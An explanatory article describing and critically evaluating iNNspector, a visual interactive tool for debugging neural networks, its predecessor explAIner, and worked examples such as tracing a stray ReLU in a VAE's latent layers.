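# iNNspector: a visual, interactive system for debugging deep neural networks

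## From explaining predictions to debugging models: explAIner and the origins of iNNspector

iNNspector is a research system that helps developers find mistakes in neural networks. It records what happens inside a network during training and displays the record interactively, so that a developer can begin with a whole family of related models, pick one, and work down through its layers to a single neuron if need be. Computer scientists call this kind of work visual analytics: interactive displays that let a person and a computer analyse data together. The system appeared in July 2024 in a preprint from ETH Zurich and the University of Konstanz, *iNNspector* by Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024). A longer account fills the middle chapter of Spinner's doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (2024).

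According to the thesis's contribution statement, Spinner came up with the idea for iNNspector and wrote the whole preprint. Mennatallah El-Assady advised and shaped the design through discussions and repeated revisions, and Daniel Fürst helped with the implementation. The system is meant for networks whose structure the developer still has to choose. Spinner argues that the structure of large language models is mostly settled and that problems arise more often in their data and outputs, so the thesis presents a separate tool for them.

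### Why a faulty network is hard to catch

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and hands on another. In a dense layer, one of the most common kinds, the calculation is

y = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming array, W is a table of weights, b is a further set of weights known as the bias, and φ is an activation function, usually a simple curve. The activation function ReLU, for instance, turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of y comes from one neuron, and the entries together are the layer's activations.

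During training, the network repeatedly processes examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still change with each input. The developer chooses two things before training, the architecture (which layers there are and how they connect) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment).

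A mistake in an ordinary program often makes it crash, but a neural network with a mistake in it usually finishes training without an error message. Training fits the weights to whatever data the network receives, so it learns something even when the developer has prepared the data incorrectly. Spinner notes that the results often just get slightly worse.

One developer whom Spinner interviewed had put a sigmoid activation function in the last layer of a network meant to predict a quantity. A sigmoid maps every number into the range between 0 and 1, so the network could never output 20, for example. The software reports no error, because the same layer would be sensible in a network that outputs a probability. The developer sees only a poor score, which could also come from the data, the layer sizes, the training settings or many other causes. Another developer listed timestamps that nobody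 had converted to UTC, matrix indices in the wrong order, and an activation function that made the training signal fade on its way back through the layers.

With cases like these in mind, Spinner and colleagues define debugging a deep learning model (a network with many layers) as finding and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data, during or after training. Developers do this by repeatedly correcting their own understanding of the model through a structured analysis of its architecture, hyperparameters, performance scores, learned features, activations and outputs. Spinner and colleagues' definition is broad. They think the same analysis is worthwhile when nothing is visibly wrong, and much of it concerns the developer's understanding, which is harder to check than whether an error has been fixed.

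### explAIner: explanations inside the developer's own tools

Spinner's earlier system approached the problem through the model's outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) methods show why a model gave an output, for example by marking the parts of an image that mattered most. LIME, a well-known method, varies an input, observes how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a score from the output back through the layers until each pixel has a share of it. By 2019 many such methods existed, but a lot of them were only stand-alone prototypes. Most developers had heard of them but seldom used them. With *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) set out to bring these methods into software that developers were already using.

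The paper has a theoretical half, built around two notions. A model state is one configuration of a trained model, with its particular parameters and weights. An explainer is any component that takes one or more model states and returns one of two things: an explanation, such as a chart or a sentence, or a transition function

f: MS_x → MS_y

which leads from model state x to model state y. The authors sort explainers by how many states they take in and which parts of a state they use, by whether they cover all the data or only a sample, by whether they cover the whole model or a piece of it, and by what they depend on. LIME takes a single state, works on one sample, treats the model as a sealed box and returns an explanation. A tool that compared two trained models and recommended new settings would take two states and return a transition function.

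Explanations help users understand a model and diagnose its problems. Transition functions then refine the model, which produces a new state, and the cycle starts again. Improving a model therefore means moving through the space of its possible states towards one that suits the task better.

explAIner places eight mechanisms for monitoring and steering around the cycle. Model quality monitoring tracks accuracy, bias and uncertainty from one model state to the next, and data shift scoring measures whether the incoming data have drifted. Search space exploration tries out possible improvements and previews them before the user commits to any, while comparative analytics shows model states side by side. XAI strategies determine how much guidance the user gets and in what form. Provenance tracking logs the user's decisions, and reporting and trust building uses that log to justify them to other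 people. The eighth mechanism, knowledge generation, seems more like the goal of the whole process. It covers what the user learns about the model and, in some systems, what the model learns from the user.

The practical half was a plugin for TensorBoard, the standard viewer for models built with the TensorFlow library. It added one tab each for understanding, diagnosis, refinement and reporting. The diagnosis tab showed the model as a graph beside a toolbox of explainers. Explainers that cover the full model were at the top of the toolbox, and those that inspect single parts were at the bottom. To run LIME, the user chose a sample, and a server loaded the saved model and sent back a prediction with its explanation. The user could save results to a strip called the provenance bar, which kept them across all the tabs.

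Spinner and colleagues walk through one full cycle with a network that has misread a handwritten seven. The user applies LRP and a second method that highlights influential pixels, and explAIner suggests adding convolutional layers, which scan an image for small local patterns. With those layers, the network reads the digit correctly, and both methods show it relying on the relevant strokes. The highlighted pixels alone do not show which layer to change. The suggestion came from built-in rules of thumb that take into account the graph, the apparent task and earlier findings.

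### What nine people made of it

Nine people tried explAIner in sessions of about an hour. Two were novices who had never built a network, two were model users who analysed linguistic data, and five were developers familiar with TensorFlow and TensorBoard. All worked with a simple and a more complex network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A member of the research team sat with each participant, who thought aloud while trying to understand, diagnose and refine the networks. The researchers also interviewed participants before and after the session to compare their expectations with their experience. They wanted to know what to improve and whether their framework could already accommodate those improvements. They did not compare explAIner with another tool or count the faults people found, so the results are opinions given in the presence of one of the system's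 makers.

Every participant considered the system valuable, and they generally liked the diagnosis tab and the provenance bar. About half thought the system was too complex for beginners. The complaints are relevant to the work that followed.

Many participants disliked the model graph, which explAIner took from TensorBoard, and the most common request was for a simpler one. Some developers would have preferred to see the code. Spinner and colleagues attribute these complaints to TensorBoard and argue that they don't affect the framework itself. This is partly fair, but users had to use the graph to apply explainers to single parts of the model.

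Many participants also distrusted the explainers' results. The supplement to Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues' *explAIner* lists each participant's comments, and six of the nine said that they did not trust the results. These six were both novices and four of the five developers, but neither of the model users. The worry was therefore common among developers, the people best placed to act on an explanation. The system already attached a description to every explainer, and the paper proposed explaining the explanations too, for example by displaying the simple model that LIME had fitted.

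The authors ran into the last problem themselves. TensorBoard keeps each plugin in its own tab with its own data, so anything that had to span several tabs, like the provenance bar, took special effort. Users also built models in TensorFlow but analysed them in TensorBoard, with no easy way to join the two. The authors concluded that a system for the full cycle would need its own, more specialised architecture.

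### What iNNspector kept and what it changed

iNNspector does leave TensorBoard behind, for a separate application with its own recording and its own interface. The thesis traces two more changes to the 2019 study. Participants' dislike of the graph called for simpler and more focused views of a model, and their wish to merge understanding with diagnosis persuaded Spinner to drop the fixed phases. Spinner drew these lines in 2024, with iNNspector already built, so they may be tidier than the actual history.

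A deeper motive was dissatisfaction with XAI methods as debugging tools. Spinner and colleagues object that LIME and LRP explain one input at a time, so they can expose only problems that some available input triggers. They give the example of a Tesla whose autopilot mistook the moon for a traffic light. Neither method could have revealed this problem in advance unless the test data had included pictures of the moon. They also object that both methods work on finished predictions and do not let developers trace errors back to the architecture.

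The second objection seems stronger. The first also applies to much of iNNspector, since activations exist only for inputs that someone has fed in, and a test set without a moon would yield no moon activations either. Only the weights and the architecture avoid that limit. On the second objection, the 2019 study recorded distrust of the explainers and some doubt about whether a tool could suggest good refinements, but it did not measure whether explanations led anyone to a better architecture. The case against relying on XAI methods here therefore rests mostly on principle.

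If many faults lie in the architecture, a debugging tool has to track changes to it, but the 2019 framework was inconsistent about such changes. Under its definitions, retraining a model moves it to a new state, whereas changing the architecture produces a different model with its own search space. Yet in the same paper, changing the architecture fixed the misread seven, and switching architecture counted among the refinements that a transition function could express. El-Assady had written most of that part of the paper. Spinner rewrote it for the thesis and made architecture part of the model state, which removes the contradiction.

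iNNspector goes further and makes the descent of one model from another the top level of its display. This is the tree of models, a graph that links each version to the version or versions it came from. A developer who swaps a layer and sees accuracy fall can look at the two versions as parent and child. The nearest thing in explAIner was the provenance bar, which held whatever the user had thought to save.

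iNNspector also kept explAIner's idea of a toolbox, with tools that the user applies to parts of a graph. explAIner had four low-level checks that needed only the model, not a particular input: MinMax, HistoTrend, a check for dead weights and a check for saturated weights. It could also mark parts of the graph that differed strongly from others of the same type. These features seem to be the origin of iNNspector's interestingness measures, which are statistics that score how far a part's data stray from a baseline.

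iNNspector does not include explAIner's XAI methods, so a developer who wants to see which pixels drove a wrong answer still needs another tool. Spinner lists a connection to explAIner, which would bring LIME and LRP into the iNNspector toolbox, as future work. iNNspector also has a narrower audience than explAIner because it is only for developers.

### Three developers and five requirements

To find out what such a tool should do, the authors interviewed three working developers about their habits, their software and the time-consuming faults they had faced. All three described much the same routine. They take a promising architecture from a paper or a code repository, adapt it, train it, and adjust it by trial and error until the results satisfy them. They keep track of versions with file names, folders and small scripts alongside TensorBoard. Only one debugged models systematically, and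 only "occasionally", when performance was fundamentally off. The others kept adjusting, switched to a new architecture, or sometimes tried an XAI method on a few samples.

From these conversations Spinner and colleagues drew five requirements:

1. Model management, above all a way to see what changed between versions and to compare them.
2. Performance measures such as loss and accuracy, plus running time where speed matters.
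3. A picture of the architecture, abstract when comparing several models and detailed when studying one.
4. Access to weights and activations, including how they develop during training.
5. Guidance through all this material, with automatic detection of careless mistakes such as applying an activation function twice after the same layer.

Three developers is a small sample, and they disagreed about the fourth requirement. Some could describe cases where they had needed to see activations in detail, while others had no interest in weights or activations and wanted summaries. The interviewers also presented their early ideas for the system towards the end of each session, including navigation by a graph at several depths, so it is hard to say how much of the list the developers would have produced unprompted.

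The fifth requirement, which concerns careless mistakes, is probably the best supported, because people outside the interviews told similar stories. One had followed a tutorial on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, but mistakenly trained the network to output class labels. Another had spent hours on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses inputs into a random code with a controlled distribution and reconstructs them from it. Training stalled and the reconstructions were poor because a stray activation function distorted the distribution of the code. A plot of the code's values next to the architecture would have revealed the mistake quickly. A worked example for iNNspector uses a nearly identical fault.

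The interviewers also asked about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images from random numbers while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The developer has to decide how many random numbers the first network starts from. But here the participants preferred to rely on experience and established practice rather than inspect the responses of single neurons: "in a GAN, always use 100." Spinner takes the remark as proof of how much guesswork goes into building networks and how badly the field needs systematic inspection. It could equally mean that a rule of thumb that works well enough takes no effort, and that developers will give it up only for a tool that is very quick to use.

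## What iNNspector records and how it organises the data

Developers who train a network with Keras, the Python library that iNNspector plugs into, usually record a curve of loss and accuracy and save some checkpoints, which are copies of the model. Keras' standard component for saving checkpoints, *ModelCheckpoint*, stores the whole model or just its weights, either after every epoch (one pass through the training data) or after a set number of batches. Developers can then reload a model and continue training. *ModelCheckpoint* can also keep only the best version so far and overwrite the rest.

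Spinner and colleagues argue that this is not enough for effective debugging. A loss curve reduces the whole network to one number per epoch, so it can show that something is wrong but not where. The weights are numerous and hard to interpret, and on their own they don't show how a layer responds to an actual image. To see that, the developer needs activations, which ordinary checkpoints leave out.

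Anyone who still has the saved model and the test images can recompute the activations by running the images through again. The argument for recording them is mostly about effort. Developers rarely look inside a model because each look means setting up logging, perhaps retraining, and building a chart they will use once. Some information is lost unless somebody records it, such as the intermediate stages of training when only the best checkpoint is kept, or which earlier model a new one came from. *Comgra* (2024) starts from much the same premise. It describes an open-source library for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, that extracts a model's internal activations so that developers can test one hypothesis after another without rerunning the model.

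### The data space

Spinner and colleagues therefore want to make everything available. They define a deep learning experiment as the entire process of building, diagnosing and refining models for one task, which covers many training runs and many versions of a model. The experiment's data space is all the data that arise in it, which they sort into four categories.

| Category | Form | Kind of data | Example | Changes during training? |
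|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | G = (V, E) | Tree of models | A model and its two variants | No |
| | | Architecture graph | The order of a model's layers | No |
| Scalar | ℝ | Hyperparameters | Batch size | No |
| | | Metrics | Loss, accuracy | Yes |
| High-dimensional | ℝⁿ | Inputs and outputs | Images | No |
| | | Weights | The bias of a dense layer | Yes |
| | | Activations | A layer's response to one image | Yes |
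| Function | ℝⁿ → ℝⁿ | Structural | Reshaping an array | No |
| | | Mathematical | Convolution | No |

In the first row, V is a set of nodes and E is a set of links between them. In the tree of models, each node is a model, and each link connects a model to one derived from it. The structure is not strictly a tree, because a developer may combine the good features of two models in a third, which then has two parents. In an architecture graph, the nodes are layers or single operations, and the links show where the data flows.

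The dense layer y = φ(Wx + b) contains most of these categories. W and b are weights. y is an activation, and so is x, except in the first layer, where x is the input. The multiplication, the addition and φ are functions, and their order is structural. Training changes W and b, and therefore y, but it doesn't change φ.

Functions are an awkward fourth category because they are also the building blocks of the architecture graph. A participant in the later user study pointed this out, and the authors added a cross-reference. Another participant found no place for settings like the batch size, and the authors adopted the first participant's suggestion to classify them as constant scalars.

 

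The list also omits gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight, and the iNNspector checkpoint has no place to store them. Yet one of the developers interviewed beforehand had named a fading training signal as a typical fault. The comgra library shows how gradients flow through the network, whereas an iNNspector user would have to infer the problem from weights that barely change between checkpoints.

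### Constant data as a map

The last column of the table matters because a layer keeps its place in the architecture graph from the first checkpoint to the last, even though its weights differ in every one. The developer can therefore find a layer in the graph and request its weights or activations at any stage of training. Metrics are attached to models in the same way. Spinner and colleagues call the graph the structural backbone. Because it stays the same, iNNspector can draw it once instead of animating it over the course of training.

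Batch sizes and test images are also constant, but only the structural data have links to follow. The authors classify the tree of models as constant even though it grows as the work goes on. They argue that the architectures do not depend on training and could have been fixed from the start. This is a slightly odd argument, because developers usually choose the next architecture after seeing how the last one trained. However, the map only requires that training a model never moves it in the tree, which is true.

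Hyperparameters are less reliably constant, as the authors partly acknowledge by writing "usually". In an example from Keras, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 4 per cent every 100,000 steps.

### Six choices that define a display

The data has to be displayed in a usable form, since a table of 100,000 weights is of little use. The authors describe every display as a combination of six choices, which they call design dimensions. Spinner gives the combination for an ordinary loss curve, and the thesis and the preprint both include a worked example that compares architectures.

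| Dimension | Options | Loss curve | Comparing architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The four categories | Scalar | Structural (user's choice) |
| Task | Assessment, verification, comparison | Assessment | Comparison (user's choice) |
| Level of abstraction | Several models, one model, layers, neurons or weights | One model | Several models (follows from the task) |
| Representation | Visual or verbal | Visual | Either (user's choice) |
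| Processing | None, transformation, aggregation, statistics | None | Follows from the representation |
| Dependencies | Dataset, type of model, type of layer | None | No dataset needed |

To compare architectures, the user first chooses structural data and then sets the task to comparison. This task requires more than one model, which fixes the level of abstraction. The user can still choose between a visual and a verbal display. A visual display requires a transformation that turns the stored architectures into a drawn graph, while a verbal display requires statistics about them. After this choice, every dimension has a value and the system can create the display. The user never chooses the dependencies, because the other dimensions determine them. For example, activations always depend on a dataset, unlike an architecture, which exists before any data is fed in.

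The rule that a comparison involves several models works for whole architectures but not in general. A developer may well want to compare two layers of the same model, as one of the paper's worked examples does. The entry "none" for the loss curve's dependencies is also debatable. The chart needs no dataset once the loss is recorded, but the loss is always calculated on particular data, which causes problems later.

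Each iNNspector tool comes with most of the choices already made, including which data to fetch and how to process them, so users don't have to fill in all six fields. The scheme is more useful to people who write new tools, as a checklist of what they have to decide.

### From the training script to the browser

To get a model into iNNspector, the developer adds a few lines to an ordinary Keras script. In this sketch, `InnspectorCheckpoint` and `save_to_database` are stand-in names, the identifiers are shortened, and the details of the sample data are left out:

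```python
def make_innspector_header():               # new
    return {
        "id": "b2",
        "name": "mnist_dense_skip",
        "label": "Dense, with skip connections",
        "parents": ["a1"],
    }

header = make_innspector_header()           # new

model.compile(optimizer="adam", loss="sparse_categorical_crossentropy",
              metrics=["accuracy"])
model.fit(x_train, y_train, epochs=20,
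          callbacks=[InnspectorCheckpoint(header)])   # new callback

save_to_database(header)                    # new
```

The header identifies the model and lists its parents. iNNspector builds the tree of models only from these lists, so the tree will be wrong if a developer copies an old header and forgets to change the parent. A tool in the interface reduces this risk by generating a new header with the selected model as the parent.

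A callback is a piece of code that Keras runs at set moments during training. iNNspector's callback replaces the standard one and saves the weights, a subset of the test data, and every layer's activations for those samples. It also adds the location of the saved files to the header. After training, the developer appends this information to a model database, which also holds the metrics and figures such as the number of weights and memory consumption.

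The checkpoints themselves are HDF5 files. The HDF Group's *HDF5 Groups* compares the inside of such a file to a file system, with groups in the role of folders and datasets in the role of files. An iNNspector checkpoint has this layout:

```
checkpoint
  data_samples
    x                         sample inputs
    y_label                   correct labels, if available
    y_prediction              the model's outputs
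  layers
    (one group per layer)
      activations             one entry per sample
      mean_class_activations  one average per class
      weights                 kernel and bias, if the layer has them
```

Inputs, labels, predictions and each layer's activations are stored in the same order, so the seventh entry in each belongs to the same sample. This lets a developer go from a misclassified digit to the activations it produced in each layer. The class averages are redundant, but the authors chose to compute them once because the interface requests them so often.

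A server program, the backend, watches the folder of saved files and reloads the database when something changes. The browser interface can request the list of models, information about one model, or values from a checkpoint. Each request for high-dimensional values can include a list of operations from the Python libraries NumPy and Pandas, which the backend carries out in order. For example, a dense layer connecting the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 200 neurons has a kernel of 156,800 weights, but for a histogram the backend can sort them into 50 bins and send only the 50 counts. This reduces traffic but requires more computation, so the backend caches results to avoid repeating work for similar requests.

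### What the record costs

For their worked examples, Spinner and colleagues trained eight image classifiers and ten VAEs on MNIST and saved eleven checkpoints of each model. The 198 checkpoints took up about 70 GB, or roughly 350 MB each. At that rate, each further model would add almost 4 GB. By comparison, all 70,000 MNIST images need about 55 MB at one byte per pixel.

Most of the 70 GB is probably samples and activations, which an ordinary checkpoint does not contain. The authors play down the storage requirement by arguing that the vast majority of it comes from checkpoints, which developers mostly save anyway, but this is hard to believe given their own figures. One model in the thesis is labelled "MNIST Dense (200, 100)". If those numbers are the sizes of its hidden layers and it has ten outputs, it has 178,110 weights, which take up about 0.7 MB at four bytes each. A network would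 need nearly 90 million weights to reach 350 MB with weights alone, far more than anyone needs for MNIST.

Convolutional layers make the imbalance worse. A layer with 32 filters of size 3 × 3 on a 28 × 28 greyscale image has only 320 weights, but if its output keeps the image's size, it produces 25,088 activations per image, or about 100 KB. A thousand sample images would add 100 MB to every checkpoint for that layer.

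Spinner and colleagues offer two remedies. Developers can aggregate the data before storing them, for example by keeping only averages or histograms, but then they have to know in advance what they will want to look at. A neuron that responds with 0 to half of all sevens and with 2 to the other half has the same average as one that always responds with 1, so developers who stored only the average can't tell the two apart later. The alternative is to store no activations and compute them on demand from the saved model. Developers can then still examine any activation, but they wait longer for each result, which makes it harder to do the quick, casual inspection that the authors hope to encourage.

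iNNspector lets users restrict the displays to certain classes, such as only the fours and nines. This is easy for activations, because each one belongs to a sample with a known label. Loss and accuracy are harder to filter, because the log holds a single value for all classes together. Logging a value for every non-empty selection of n classes would require 2ⁿ − 1 versions of each metric at every point in training, or 1,023 for the ten digits. Recomputing the metric on request would require the full training and test data. iNNspector does neither and instead puts a warning symbol on the affected widgets.

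For accuracy, at least, the log could probably store fewer numbers. If it held the number of correct answers and the number of samples for each digit, the backend could add up the counts for any selection of digits and divide the total correct by the total number of samples. Ten pairs of numbers would replace the 1,023 versions. The same method works for any loss that is an average over samples, but not for metrics that depend on how samples from different classes rank against each other.

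## Tracing a fault from a family of models down to single neurons

The structural backbone takes up the centre of iNNspector's browser window. A developer begins at level 3 (L3) with several models, double-clicks one to see its layers at L2, and double-clicks a layer to reach its neurons and weights at L1. A row of links shows the path taken and lets the developer return to higher levels. In an early version, developers could open several graphs at different levels at once. Spinner and colleagues found that this crowded the screen and made it hard to keep track of the whole, so the current version shows one graph at a time.

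### The three levels

At L3, each model appears as a box with its name, ID and a miniature of its architecture. The original model is on the left, with its descendants to the right. The width of the line between parent and child shows the relative change in the number of trainable weights, and the developer can hover over the line to see the exact figures.

This number does not reflect some important changes. Widening a layer alters it, but adding or removing a ReLU leaves the line unchanged because a ReLU has no weights. Changing the learning rate or the loss function also leaves the line unchanged.

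At L2, each box is a layer, labelled with its name, type and output size, and the lines show how data flow between layers. Each box contains a smaller graph of the operations inside the layer. In the last layer of a classifier, for example, these are multiplication by the kernel, addition of the bias and a softmax, which turns the results into probabilities. A user can therefore spot a stray activation function at L2 by looking inside the layer's box.

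L1 shows individual neurons from the chosen layer and the one before it, joined by the k largest weights, with k set by the developer using a slider. Because a layer can have thousands of neurons, iNNspector shows only those that are connected by one of these weights or have one of the ten highest or ten lowest mean activations. Colour shows mean activation, from dark blue for the lowest to dark red for the highest. A separate panel lists each neuron's activation for each class and can sort the neurons by their response to one class. If a network confuses fours and nines, the developer can check which neurons respond strongly to both.

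The largest weights are not always the most important ones. A weight of 3 contributes nothing if its input neuron has an activation of 0, whereas a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 10 adds 5. Spinner and colleagues don't specify whether "largest" means largest in absolute value. If it doesn't, L1 leaves out strongly negative weights, which can matter just as much.

### Tools, comparisons and search

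To see the data behind a part of the graph, the developer picks a tool from the toolbox and clicks on that part, which usually creates a widget. Each tool works only on suitable data. *Histogram*, for example, accepts a kernel or a layer's activations, but not a single accuracy figure. Some widgets are ordinary charts, while others suit only one type of model, such as one that shows a VAE's input images next to its reconstructions. The *Note* tool creates a text box where developers can document their analysis.

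The authors first attached widgets directly to the graph, but it filled up quickly, and there was no place to show a widget when its layer was out of view. Widgets now sit in a separate panel, sorted by level. Hovering over a layer highlights its widgets and vice versa, and a button on each widget takes the developer back to the part it came from.

To compare widgets, the developer drags them into a group and opens them side by side. Widgets with compatible data can share a scale or merge into one chart. Without a shared scale, each histogram fills its own frame, so two can look identical even if one distribution is ten times as wide as the other. iNNspector also links samples across widgets, so hovering over a misread digit in one scatterplot highlights it in the others. The developer can then follow one image through several layers.

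A search panel helps developers find parts in large graphs, but only if they already know what to look for. Searching for convolutional layers adds small badges to those layers at L2 and to the models that contain them at L3, so a developer can tell convolutional models from dense ones without opening any. The panel can also find larger patterns, such as skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers.

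### Scoring what looks unusual

Interestingness measures are meant for developers who don't yet know what to look for. Spinner and colleagues let the baseline for these measures be a fixed value, a distribution or a set of rules, drawn from the subject matter, other data or the user.

In the authors' example of a learned rule, a pooling layer (which shrinks an image) follows a convolutional layer in 85 per cent of cases, while a reshape operation follows another reshape in only 2 per cent. Two reshapes in a row would get a high score. Rules like this would suit the careless mistakes that the interviewed developers wanted a tool to catch. However, the measures the authors describe for the working system are all statistics of weights and activations, so they can detect a misplaced operation only if it distorts those values.

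iNNspector computes the skew, variance, minimum and maximum of a distribution, and the divergence of its shape from several baselines, at the lowest level where the data occur. It treats each type of variable separately because the variance of a bias, for instance, is not comparable with that of an activation. It then normalises the scores, combines them over layers and models, and colours the graph from blue (low) to red (high).

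Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a variable X with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula is

skew(X) = E[((X − m) / s)³]

where E stands for the average. The cube keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations extra weight, so a long tail to the right produces a positive skew.

As an illustration, suppose that a layer's values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its skew is 0 because it is symmetrical. Passing the values through a ReLU gives Y = max(0, X), with

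- E[Y] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
- E[Y²] = 1/2
- E[Y³] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

The variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The average cubed deviation is 0.798 − 3 × 0.399 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.399³ ≈ 0.326. Dividing this by 0.341^1.5 ≈ 0.199 gives a skew of about 1.64.

A high skew score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because developers put ReLUs in hidden layers on purpose, and a healthy network therefore has many strongly skewed activations. The score will colour these layers too, so the developer has to know which layers should be symmetrical.

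Normalisation can also make a layer look faulty when nothing is wrong. Spinner and colleagues don't give their formula, but if it rescales the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, three layers with variances of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 receive scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and one of them turns red.

Combining scores can cause the opposite problem by hiding a local fault. If one layer in fifty scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.02, and the model looks harmless at L3. Using the maximum would preserve the warning, but then every model with even one odd layer would be flagged.

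### Choosing a classifier for a small device

Spinner and colleagues demonstrate the system with three use cases that they call real-world, but they wrote the stories themselves, based on developers' accounts, and trained the MNIST models to go with them. The cases therefore show that a developer could trace each problem with iNNspector, but not that one who didn't already know the answer would do so. They say the cases will use all the system's mechanisms, but none of the cases goes down to L1 or uses the search.

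In the first story, a developer needs an image classifier for a device with little storage and computing power. The initial model reaches 88 per cent accuracy after 20 epochs. The developer trains variants with other layer types and sizes, then applies three tools to the whole family at L3 to compare accuracy, estimated running time and file size. Two models look promising, so the developer merges their loss curves into one chart to compare loss on training and held-out data, and picks the model that seems to generalise better.

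This part of the case is convincing because the charts show the quantities the developer cares about. However, the running time is only an estimate and would need to be checked on the device.

The developer then goes down to L2 and looks at the kernels. In layer two, the variance of the weights rises considerably during training, while many weights in layer three stay close to zero. The developer concludes that layer two is a bottleneck limiting the flow of information. The developer then shifts capacity between the two layers and gets better models.

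The kernel distributions don't establish a bottleneck. Weights usually start close to zero, so those in layer three may have stayed there because the layer is larger than it needs to be, or because little of the training signal reaches it. If layer two uses a ReLU, there is an even simpler problem. A ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for any positive number c, so

W₃φ(W₂x + b₂) = (W₃/c) φ(cW₂x + cb₂)

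With c = 10, the variance of layer two's weights is a hundred times larger and layer three's weights are ten times closer to zero. The histograms resemble the ones in the story, but the network computes the same function as before.

The improvement after the change is better evidence. However, the authors report no accuracy for the new models, and resizing two layers can help for other reasons. A fairer test would widen layer two in one variant, add the same number of weights elsewhere in another, and train each variant several times from different random starting weights. iNNspector would be well suited to comparing the results.

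### Balancing the two losses of a VAE

The second case concerns a VAE that is supposed to generate new images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced VAEs in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). For each entry of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network then draws

z = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z. After training, the developer can feed the decoder random codes from the standard normal distribution to get new images. This works well only if the codes in training had a similar distribution.

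The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q departs from another distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)) dz

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. When q is a normal distribution and p is the standard normal, the integral reduces to

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

for each entry of the code. Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive this step by step. The term μ² pulls the means towards 0, and the terms with σ² are smallest when σ² = 1.

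A VAE adds this divergence to a reconstruction loss, and the two conflict. If every image had μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence would be zero, but the codes would be pure noise. Good reconstructions need precise codes that differ from image to image. Spinner and colleagues write that no formula gives the right balance, because it depends on the data, the model and human perception. However, *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) relates the relative weight of the two terms to the variance of the decoder's errors.

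In the story, the developer trains several VAEs with different weightings of reconstruction loss and KL divergence, then judges the reconstructions by eye and the latent codes by their variance score. The model with a 25:75 balance between the two losses has a latent variance of 2.02, and the 90:10 model has 12.38. Plots of each entry in the code also show more even distributions in the 25:75 model, which Spinner and colleagues consider better suited to generating images.

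The target variance is 1, so 2.02 is much closer but still about twice the target. This value also pools all ten entries of the code. If the entries have the same mean, nine with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 11.2 would give 2.02, so the separate plots are needed.

Even a variance of 1 would not guarantee a good model. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a failure in which the encoder outputs nearly the standard normal distribution for every image. The codes have almost the ideal variance, but the reconstructions are blurry. The developer also has to look at the images. The case includes no reconstruction scores for the two models.

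The loss balance probably doesn't explain the difference either. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) proposes a sanity check called the variance law, under which μ² + σ² should average 1 over all images. If it does, the variance of the codes cannot exceed 1. In principle this holds for any loss balance, because a network whose codes are too spread out can shrink them all by the same factor and let the decoder scale them back up, which lowers the KL divergence without affecting the reconstructions. A variance of 12.38 therefore suggests that training was unfinished or that something kept the encoder from shrinking its codes.

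### A stray ReLU in the latent block

In the third case, the developer finds a likely cause. The developer keeps adjusting the balance, but either the images or the distribution of the codes remains poor. The code plots from the previous case are strongly skewed, so the developer switches on the skew score at L3. Two layers in the latent block, the part of the network that produces the code, are even more skewed. They are `z_mean`, which outputs μ, and `z_log_var`, which outputs log σ².

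At L2, the developer applies *Histogram* and finds no negative values. The graph inside the layer shows that this is because the layer's output passes through a ReLU. The developer creates a new version with *Branch Model*, removes the ReLU and retrains.

The mistake is easy to make in Keras. In Fidle's *VAE, using a custom model class (MNIST dataset)*, an example from a French deep learning course, the hidden layers have ReLUs but the layer for the means has no activation function. Someone who copies the line above and forgets to delete one argument gets the faulty version:

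```python
h = layers.Dense(16, activation="relu")(h)          # hidden layer

z_mean = layers.Dense(10, name="z_mean")(h)         # correct
z_mean = layers.Dense(10, activation="relu",
                      name="z_mean")(h)             # faulty
```

The KL divergence pulls the average of μ over all images towards 0. If μ can't be negative, the average is 0 only when μ is 0 for every image, and then the means carry no information. Otherwise the codes lean towards positive values, and the decoder is trained on fewer negative entries than it gets from random codes. Each entry of a random code comes from the standard normal distribution, so it is negative half the time.

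A ReLU on the log-variance causes a different problem. Encoders output log σ² because a variance must be positive, while a layer can output any number, as *Generative Models* explains. A variance below 1 has a negative logarithm. The ReLU keeps log σ² from going below 0, so σ² is at least 1 and the encoder can never produce a precise code.

Suppose that the decoder can tell two images apart if their means in one entry are four standard deviations apart. A sound encoder could choose means of −0.5 and 0.5 with σ = 0.25, at a KL divergence of about 1.04 per image. With ReLUs on both layers, σ is at least 1, so the means with the lowest total divergence are 0 and 4. Their divergences are 0 and 8, an average of 4, which is nearly four times as high for the same separation. As in the story, increasing the weight on the KL divergence makes the codes merge and the images blur, while reducing it lets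 the codes spread far beyond the standard normal distribution.

The fault also casts doubt on the loss-balancing case. Spinner and colleagues use the same code plots in both cases, so the models with variances of 2.02 and 12.38 probably already had the fault. A ReLU on the log-variance would keep the encoder from shrinking its codes and push their variance above 1 however the losses were weighted. The two variances would then reflect how a broken VAE responds to the loss weights.

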